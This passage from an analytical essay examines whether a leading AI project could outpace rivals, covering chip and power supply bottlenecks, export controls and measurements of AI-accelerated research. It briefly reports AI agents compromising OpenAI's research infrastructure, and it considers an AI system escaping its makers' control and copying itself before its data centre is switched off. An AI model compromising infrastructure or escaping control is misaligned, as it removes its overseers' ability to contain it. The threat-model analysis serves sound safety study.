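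Packaging joins the processor and its memory into one unit. TSMC's method, CoWoS, has been in short supply since 2023. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC could package about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and about 70,000 at the end of 2025. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000 for 2026, roughly nine times the 2023 level. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, found that packaging was still scarce in September. Nvidia had reportedly reserved more than half of TSMC's capacity (Zuhair, *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*). Other customers can use packaging companies such as Amkor and SPIL, or Intel, so packaging is one of the easier steps to replace.

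Shortages of cheap parts can also delay expensive ones. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* reported in December 2026 that Broadcom was short of optical components and circuit boards as well as wafers.

### Why money does not quickly bring more chips

In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging but only about 12% of its advanced processor output. Phones and computers used most of the rest. All the main AI chips then began moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process at about the same time. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI will take just under 60% of that process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

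AI companies have grown partly by taking wafers from phone makers, but they cannot do this for much longer. Going from 86% of the output to all of it would increase their supply by only 16%.

Memory supply is similarly limited. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if consumer device sales fell by a quarter, the freed memory would equal nearly 80% of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needed in 2026. But HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory, so converting all the freed capacity would yield only about a quarter more HBM.

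TSMC has run out of cleanroom space for more machines, and new cleanrooms take years to build. Chiam and colleagues expected it to fall short of demand until about 2028. The shortage is partly a result of TSMC's caution, as its capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, about three years into the AI boom. It planned to spend $56 billion in 2026, according to TweakTown's *TSMC can't keep up with AI chip demand*. Epoch AI puts total capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year.

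Suppliers have good reason to be careful about expanding, because they pay for a factory years before it earns anything, and memory makers were left with a glut only a few years ago. A project that expected a takeoff would want them to start building long beforehand. To persuade them, it would have to pay in advance or show what its AI could do, and its rivals buy from the same suppliers.

A shortage can also help a leader, because when the number of chips is fixed, every chip that the richest project buys is one that its rivals cannot have. TSMC decides who gets scarce wafers, and Chiam and colleagues call it a "kingmaker". They estimate that shifting a quarter of the wafers meant for phones in 2026 would yield about 1.5 million of Google's newest AI chips. Those would provide as much compute as about 3.5 million Nvidia H100s, or twice what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

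### Electricity

A data-centre building can go up quickly. In 2024 xAI turned a disused factory in Memphis into the first part of its Colossus 1 data centre in 122 days. Connecting a large site to the grid often takes much longer. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia's data-centre district, was warning some developers that they could wait up to seven years.

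Many developers have therefore decided to generate their own electricity, usually from gas, and have run into another shortage, this time of gas turbines. Siemens Energy, GE Vernova and Mitsubishi Heavy make more than 70% of them, according to Energy Central's *AI-Driven Demand for Gas Turbines Risks a New Energy Crunch*. Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy cited in Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*, found that orders had reached 110 gigawatts in late 2025, when factories could make 60 to 70 gigawatts a year.

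Estimates of the wait for a gas turbine differ. EUCI gives about three years for Siemens Energy, but a Siemens Energy sales executive said in April 2026 that the company was filling orders for 2030 and 2031, according to Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026). S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) gives five years for the industry, and Wood Mackenzie six. The wait probably depends on the turbine's size and the buyer's location.

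A single rich AI project might not have to wait so long for turbines, because it could pay a few other customers for their places in the queue. GE Vernova had orders and reservations for 116 gigawatts by mid-2026 (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026), about 60 times the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The industry as a whole could not shorten its wait this way.

### Who owns the chips

According to Epoch AI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle own about two thirds of the world's AI compute, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Epoch's more detailed calculation gives a share of 71% for the end of 2025.

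OpenAI rents compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI notes that xAI, before SpaceX acquired it, was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the compute it used.

Google is the least dependent of the leading developers on outside suppliers. It owns more compute than any other company, mostly chips of its own design, and it has its own data centres and AI laboratory. It still needs TSMC to make its processors and the three memory companies to supply HBM.

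### What projects have built for themselves

Google began using its own AI chips, called TPUs, in 2015. OpenAI is developing its own chip with Broadcom. OpenAI has agreed to take 10 gigawatts of these chips, but they had not shipped in volume by July 2026, according to Air Street.

Using Google's or Amazon's chips makes a developer less dependent on Nvidia and may save it money, but does little to reduce its dependence on the rest of the supply chain. Both companies are moving their chips to the same 3-nanometre process as Nvidia, so a developer that uses several kinds of chip may still rely on one manufacturer for all of them.

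OpenAI's disclosed contracts add up to 26 gigawatts, about 14 times what it had in operation at the end of 2025. Anthropic's add up to 6 gigawatts, though it has not disclosed all of its agreements in gigawatts. A contract can take years to become a working data centre. Among the projects Air Street could track that use Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell systems, about 100,000 chips were running in July, 309,000 were being installed and 1.66 million were only announced. Air Street probably understates the industry's progress, since its count misses many private data centres. The 100,000 running chips amount to less than 2% of Epoch's estimate of all the AI compute in operation six months earlier.

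Anthropic has also announced plans to own more of its infrastructure. In November 2025 it said it would spend $50 billion on data centres in Texas and New York with the company Fluidstack, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. xAI has gone furthest in generating power on site, installing gas turbines beside Colossus 1 instead of waiting for a full grid connection. A project that does this depends less on the local utility but more on turbine makers and gas pipelines.

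No leading developer makes its own advanced chips. Elon Musk told Tesla's shareholders in November 2025 that the company would probably have to build an enormous chip factory, but a newcomer would be starting far behind TSMC, and TSMC itself has needed years to build in a new country. It announced its first Arizona factory in 2020. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, describes the state of the site after five years of construction, and GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) adds the latest dates:

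- The first factory is making 4-nanometre chips and increasing its output.
- The second was due to receive equipment in late 2026 and to start volume production in the second half of 2027.
- The third should receive equipment in September 2027.
- Workers were preparing the site of the fourth in July 2026.
- TSMC broke ground on the fifth on 4 December 2026 and has given no date for production.

The whole plan will cost $265 billion and make the United States less dependent on Taiwan, but AI companies will be no less dependent on TSMC.

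### How far a project could go on the chips it has

Chips keep working after their maker stops selling them, though they break down fairly slowly over time. In 2024, while Meta was training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of the chips in a year at that rate, but many of the faults were probably less serious.

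A project could also shift chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI could have roughly doubled its research compute in 2025 by no longer selling access to its models. A project could rent or buy chips from others too, at least until the leading developers had taken most of the world's supply.

The compute a project already has may be enough for a short takeoff. Suppose a leader has 2.5 times as much compute as its closest rival and gets no more, while the rival's compute grows 2.5-fold a year. The two are level after one year, and after two years the leader has 40% as much as the rival. But if the leader's software becomes a hundred times as efficient in the first year, a rival still using the old software will be far behind even with equal hardware. Access to new chips matters much more if the takeoff lasts three or four years, or if the rival learns the new methods.

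A project could probably get through a software intelligence explosion without new chips if it could keep using the chips it already had. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that access depends on the companies that rent them computing capacity.

### Who could cut a project off

The suppliers that are hardest to replace would take the longest to stop a project.

| Who refuses to supply it | When the project would feel it |
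|---|---|
| Electricity company | Within minutes or hours |
| Cloud company | Within about a day |
| Nvidia or another chip seller | After weeks, when deliveries run out |
| TSMC | After about four months |
| ASML | After a year or more |

A cloud company can cut off a customer almost at once. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler with little more than a day's notice. A cutoff by TSMC would take longer to have an effect. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes a processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, so if TSMC stopped work on a customer's wafers, chips already past that stage could still arrive. If ASML stopped selling machines to chipmakers, the effect would take longer still. TSMC's second Arizona factory needs most of a year to go from receiving machines to volume production, and those chips then need packaging. ASML could have an effect sooner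 if it also refused to repair machines that chipmakers already use.

In a takeoff that lasted weeks or a few months, only cloud companies, electricity suppliers and governments could stop the leading project. TSMC and ASML would matter in a takeoff that lasted years.

Cloud companies have strong reasons not to cut off an AI company that is pulling ahead. Google and Amazon sell computing to Anthropic and own shares in it, so they profit when it succeeds. They have also built data centres that would be hard to fill if such a large customer left. Google competes with Anthropic in AI and might want to hold it back, but cutting it off would lose Google money and bring a lawsuit for breaking a contract. Google would probably do better to ask for higher prices, more shares or access to Anthropic's best model. A cloud company may also not know that a customer is pulling ahead, particularly if the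 customer has stopped releasing models.

A company that rents chips to an AI project would have a much better reason to cut the project off if it learned that the AI system had escaped its makers' control. It could then switch off the data centre, though perhaps not before the system had copied itself elsewhere. In a takeover scenario, a project that rents its chips is therefore somewhat safer for everyone else than one that owns both its chips and its power supply.

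If a project loses a company that rents it chips, it may struggle to find another. In early 2026, Chiam and colleagues asked every specialist cloud company they knew for small groups of chips and found that customers had already reserved everything.

Governments can intervene at several points in the supply chain at once. The American government has authority over Nvidia and most of the companies that rent out data centers. In June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw two models in the United States, where Anthropic's main suppliers operate. It could also help the leading AI project by ordering utilities to connect it first or by directing scarce chips to it.

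Some interruptions would affect every project. A war over Taiwan could stop most production of advanced chips, leaving each project with the chips it already had. The leader would then keep its advantage in compute for years, because rivals could no longer buy enough chips to overtake it.

### What the export controls on China achieved

The longest test of cutting off a competitor began in October 2022, when the United States barred companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips and many of the machines used to make them. The Netherlands had already stopped ASML from shipping EUV machines to China.

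These measures have probably left Chinese developers with much less compute, and China has received only about a seventh as much as the United States since 2022. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and had gone back to Nvidia's. The controls do not explain the whole gap, since the Chinese government later discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that the controls allowed.

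Chinese companies found several ways round the controls:

- Nvidia and AMD designed weaker chips that the rules allowed. DeepSeek trained V3 on one of these, the H800.
- Companies rented compute in other countries.
- Smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, and most likely about 140,000, according to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.
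- Huawei obtained more than two million processors from TSMC through other companies, the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025.

Epoch AI's figures leave out smuggled chips. The 140,000 smuggled chips would add less than a tenth to the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies had acquired by the end of 2025, though smuggling in other years would add more.

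The American government has also changed its position on which chips can be sold to China. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is much more powerful than the chips designed to meet the earlier rules. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia hired Amkor to package H200s for China when it heard that licences were coming.

China's chipmaking has grown, but this growth doesn't show that it can replace TSMC. SMIC, its largest contract chipmaker, increased its revenue by 20% in the second quarter of 2026 and reached 5.4% of the world market, just behind Samsung's 5.9% (Su, 2026, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*). Much of that growth came from parts for computers, supporting chips for AI servers and memory. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes on older ones, which is slower and wastes more chips.

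Despite having much less compute, Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind the leading American models. The controls seem to have limited their chip supply much more than the quality of their models. Distillation and published research helped them keep up.

A company could not respond as China did. It has no chipmaker or diplomats of its own, and its home government might be the one that wants to stop it. But China also had years to adjust, and a project in the middle of a takeoff might need only a few months.

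### What better AI could speed up

A leader whose software stopped improving would want more and better chips as soon as possible, and its AI could save much of the time people now spend thinking. Suppose a new chip takes 24 months to design, four to make and package, and three to install. AI that could design it overnight would cut the total from 31 months to seven.

The last seven months would be harder to shorten. A chipmaker builds a processor in dozens of layers and must print, etch and clean each one before starting the next. Wafers also wait for machines. Better scheduling could shorten those waits, and TSMC could process a favoured customer's wafers ahead of others.

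AI might get more chips out of existing factories too, for example by finding the causes of defects. But companies have already started on the obvious improvements. TSMC has been moving some production steps to other factories, and Chiam and colleagues expected it to run its 3-nanometre lines at over 100% of their nominal capacity in late 2026. ASML made 28% of its third-quarter sales, €3.29 billion, from servicing and upgrading chipmaking machines already in use.

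Even with good plans for a new chip factory, builders have to pour concrete, install cleanrooms, and connect power and ultrapure water. Engineers then have to tune the machines using test wafers. If a full test takes three months, they can run only four in a row each year, however quickly an AI interprets the results. They could learn more from each round by running many variations side by side and simulating others.

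Production of lithography machines is probably the hardest to speed up. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors that the German company Zeiss polishes to within a fraction of a nanometre. An AI could design a simpler machine or find a way to get the same computing power from older ones, but someone would still have to build and test the result, and ASML and its suppliers employ most of the people who know how.

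Most of these delays come from present-day equipment. Much faster factories may be physically possible, and robots could eventually build them, as in Davidson's scenarios of rapid industrial growth. But a project has to make its first robots and new machines in existing factories. Even if TSMC cooperated fully, the first chips designed by the leader's AI would take about seven months to start work. The best open-weight models have recently trailed the leaders by roughly the same time. If that lag held, followers would catch up to the leader's stalled software at about the time those chips arrived.

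## Whether AI speeds up research more inside its maker than outside

A project that cannot quickly get more chips may still pull ahead if its AI speeds up research more inside the project than AI does outside it. Two projects with the same speed-up would stay level, however large it was. Suppose AI makes a leader's research twice as fast as before, and a follower's only 1.7 times as fast because the follower works with a slightly older model. In a year the leader makes 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the follower makes 20.4, so the follower needs about two more months to get as far. If the speed-ups were 10 and 7 times, the gap after a year would be 36 months' worth of progress, and the follower would need about five more months.

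Nobody has published the same measurement of how much AI speeds up research both inside a leading AI company and among similar researchers elsewhere. Most trials and surveys cover people outside these companies, while the figures from inside come largely from the companies themselves.

### Programmers outside the companies

The best-known trial found that AI slowed programmers down. In early 2025, METR let 16 experienced open-source developers use AI on a randomly chosen subset of their tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI was saving them time, and their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points.

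That trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, but the true time savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without it.

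Holding back even a few tasks can hide much of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 10 hours alone and 9 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours alone and 2 with AI. AI saves 25% of the time on all ten tasks, but only 10% if the developer leaves out the last one.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median worker reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. When METR asked in several ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. If a researcher has AI build a chart viewer that would have taken three days by hand, the time saved is large but the research may hardly benefit.

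These estimates are self-reported, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers in the first trial misjudged their speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. Still, half the respondents regularly used Claude Code, which anyone can buy. If AI has made their work even 1.4 times as valuable, outsiders are already getting much of the benefit.

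### What the companies report about themselves

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of work by the company's researchers. OpenAI also believes it has built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

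The agents still needed a lot of help. A person stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown greatly, so the record cannot be credited to AI alone.

In July 2026 Epoch AI published an independent study of the engineers who build OpenAI's coding agent Codex, whose code is public. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each accepted change. Epoch AI then added up these estimates by day for each of 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2025, the total exceeded 24 hours on 2.0% of the contributors' working days. A year later, it did so on 8.2%.

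The starting figure is only two days out of 101, and the share was about 1% or less for the rest of 2025, so most of the rise came in 2026. The three models ranked the changes similarly, but for the typical change, the highest estimate of how long it would take was 2.5 times the lowest. The study covers a commercial product, and nobody knows whether OpenAI's researchers gained as much as its product engineers.

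Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Its staff also said Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast, and finds that very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

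### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Writing code is only part of research. METR (2026) gives an example for the whole economy. If Claude lets people do some tasks in a fifth of the time, but those tasks have only an 11% weight in total output, then output rises by about 0.11 × ln 5, or roughly 17%. METR thinks even this is probably too high, because the time savings come from jobs that people chose to bring to Claude.

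A similar calculation is possible for Anthropic. Suppose coding and everything else each count for half of a researcher's output:

output = code^½ × other work^½

If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Researchers also need compute for experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate, labour and compute each have half the weight, so a 2.8-fold increase in labour with the same compute makes research about 1.7 times as fast.

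Some of the new code is also unnecessary. AI tends to write longer programs than people do for the same purpose, and people are more likely to build things they don't need when code takes little effort to produce. The table shows how much this could matter.

| Increase in useful code | Increase in researchers' output | Increase in research with the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
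| 4 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |

The half-and-half split is a guess, and the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with reading, planning or analysing results. OpenAI expects the jobs AI does worst to take up more and more of researchers' time, and thinks overall progress will probably not keep pace with its figures on code and experiments.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

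A more direct approach is to measure how quickly a company's models get better. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 times or 3 times.

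The estimate relies mostly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Public scores on Epoch's index are roughly consistent with this. Anthropic's score rose from 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June to 174 with Fable 5.2 in November. That is about 28 points a year, twice the usual 14, but it is based on only two models, and each score could be off by about three points.

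METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. If AI supplied 80% of a doubling, it alone made progress 1.8 times as fast. By the formula above, that would take about 3.2 times as much research labour, slightly more than an eightfold increase in code would provide. So either AI also helps with work other than coding, METR's estimate is somewhat too high, or compute matters less than the formula assumes.

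METR's figure falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic may have a private advantage, but METR gives two other possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Anthropic was also catching up for part of this period. It was almost four months behind OpenAI in November 2025 and had taken the lead by June. A company that closes a four-month gap in a year progresses a third faster than the leader, even if the leader has not sped up.

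Outsiders learned of the acceleration late. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

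Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the evidence similarly and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. However, an extrapolation from about a year of faster progress could easily be wrong. Even if it is right, it doesn't show that Anthropic's rivals are falling behind, and OpenAI describes much the same change in its own research.

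### What the maker has that customers lack

The maker can use a new model before anyone else, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview. If the new model made research 2 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the old one 1.7 times, two months of early use would add as much progress as 0.6 months of research without AI. The gain is small, but it recurs with every new model, and it grows if the models improve by larger steps or the company waits longer to release them.

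The maker also pays less for its AI than outside researchers do. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 for the median researcher and more than $1.75 million for each of the top tenth. Few universities could afford even the smaller amount. If a company earns about $3.40 for every dollar of compute it spends on customers, as in the rough estimate for Anthropic, it can give its own median researcher $150,000 worth of AI for about $44,000.

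A company that uses its models before anyone else can also be the first to run into their problems. In July OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down part of its training system and paused trial-and-error training of its newest models for two weeks. Customers who receive a model after its maker has fixed such problems avoid some of that disruption.

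These advantages are largest over universities and small companies. They are much smaller over a rival such as OpenAI, which has its own unreleased models, uses them at cost and has plenty of chips.

### Mathematics and algorithms in autumn 2026

Mathematics gives a rare view of what unreleased models can do, because a company can publish a proof without releasing the model that found it. In October 2026 OpenAI's internal models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on 18 October, and a computer-checkable version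 was ready the next day. OpenAI published both on 26 October.

Earlier that month OpenAI had released hundreds of other AI-generated results, and in December one of its internal models disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. For a while, OpenAI could do mathematics that nobody in the field could do without its help. This is the best evidence so far that an unreleased model can put its owner ahead of an entire field.

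Another company soon shared OpenAI's lead. On 2 December, five weeks after OpenAI published its proof, Anthropic published a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem asks whether every operation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space leaves some smaller part of the space in place. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the mathematics site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal Anthropic model built a counterexample and that computer proof checkers accepted it. Because the two companies solved different problems, we can't tell from the dates which had the stronger model, but both could do mathematics at a level that had been out of reach for people.

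Outsiders with a public model also made a major discovery. On 23 November the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total weight (such as length) that connects every point in a network. The method makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible links. Researchers had looked for such a method for decades. Khanna and his colleagues wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had produced the main ideas, while they checked, simplified and explained them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the result in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) and wrote that week that such use of AI had become standard.

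So a company that sells its model passes on much of the model's ability to do research, at least in this field. OpenAI could have given the same problem to the same model, or to a stronger one, but it has limited staff to choose problems and check answers. Thousands of outside specialists who each try the model on the question they know best will find things that its maker never looked for. This advantage would matter less in a takeoff where the project focused only on AI research, because its own staff know that field as well as anyone.

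### Weaknesses in cryptography

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December are a better test of how close the two leaders are, since both companies worked in the same area. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say only that they made the discoveries "in recent months". They are keeping the dates secret and do not say whether they found the same weaknesses. The two were probably about level if the discoveries were days apart, but if one came in June and the other in November, the first company was five months ahead, which could be decisive in a very fast takeoff.

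Research groups that know the same literature and have similar tools often make the same discovery at nearly the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI both had decades of public work on cryptography to build on, and each would naturally have tested its models on cryptography once they were good enough at mathematics. Their models therefore probably reached this level within months of each other. This is not evidence about Google, Meta or the Chinese developers, though Anthropic and OpenAI do warn that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

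In this case customers will not get the same ability, because both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models, including those they use internally, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A skill like this can therefore stay with its owners much longer than a skill at proving theorems.

A secret attack is also more useful to its owner than a secret theorem, because it might let the owner read other people's communications. The companies say that the present weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public. But even though they are hurrying, they expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move all their own systems to standards that don't share the weaknesses. If a single project found a more serious weakness and told nobody, it might have many months to use it. The second discovery is some protection, since a project can't count on being the only one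 that knows.

### Why mathematics may be a poor guide to other fields

A mathematician needs little besides time to think, and a computer can check a finished proof quickly. Most other research requires waiting. AI researchers wait for training runs, biologists for cells to grow, and drug companies for patients to respond to treatment.

The waiting limits how much a better private model helps. Suppose a public model makes thinking 10 times as fast, a private one makes it 20 times as fast, and neither shortens the rest of the work. The table uses illustrative values for the share of the work that is thinking.

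| Field | Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up with public model | Speed-up with private model | Private model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95% | 6.9 times | 10.3 times | 49% |
| AI research | 50% | 1.8 times | 1.9 times | 5% |
| Drug testing | 10% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | less than 1% |

On these assumptions, a model that gives its owner a large lead in mathematics gives it only a very small one in AI research. The table probably understates the advantage in AI research, because a better model can also get more from each experiment by choosing better ones. Some parts of AI research are more like mathematics, because a program can score a result within minutes.

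The success of Khanna and his colleagues may be misleading in the opposite way. With a public model and their own expertise, they had nearly everything they would have had inside OpenAI. An academic who wants to improve the training of leading AI models would also need an enormous number of chips, a company's private code and data, and the results of its earlier experiments. Selling access to a model therefore spreads the ability to do mathematics widely, but the ability to do leading AI research goes mostly to the few companies that already have these resources.
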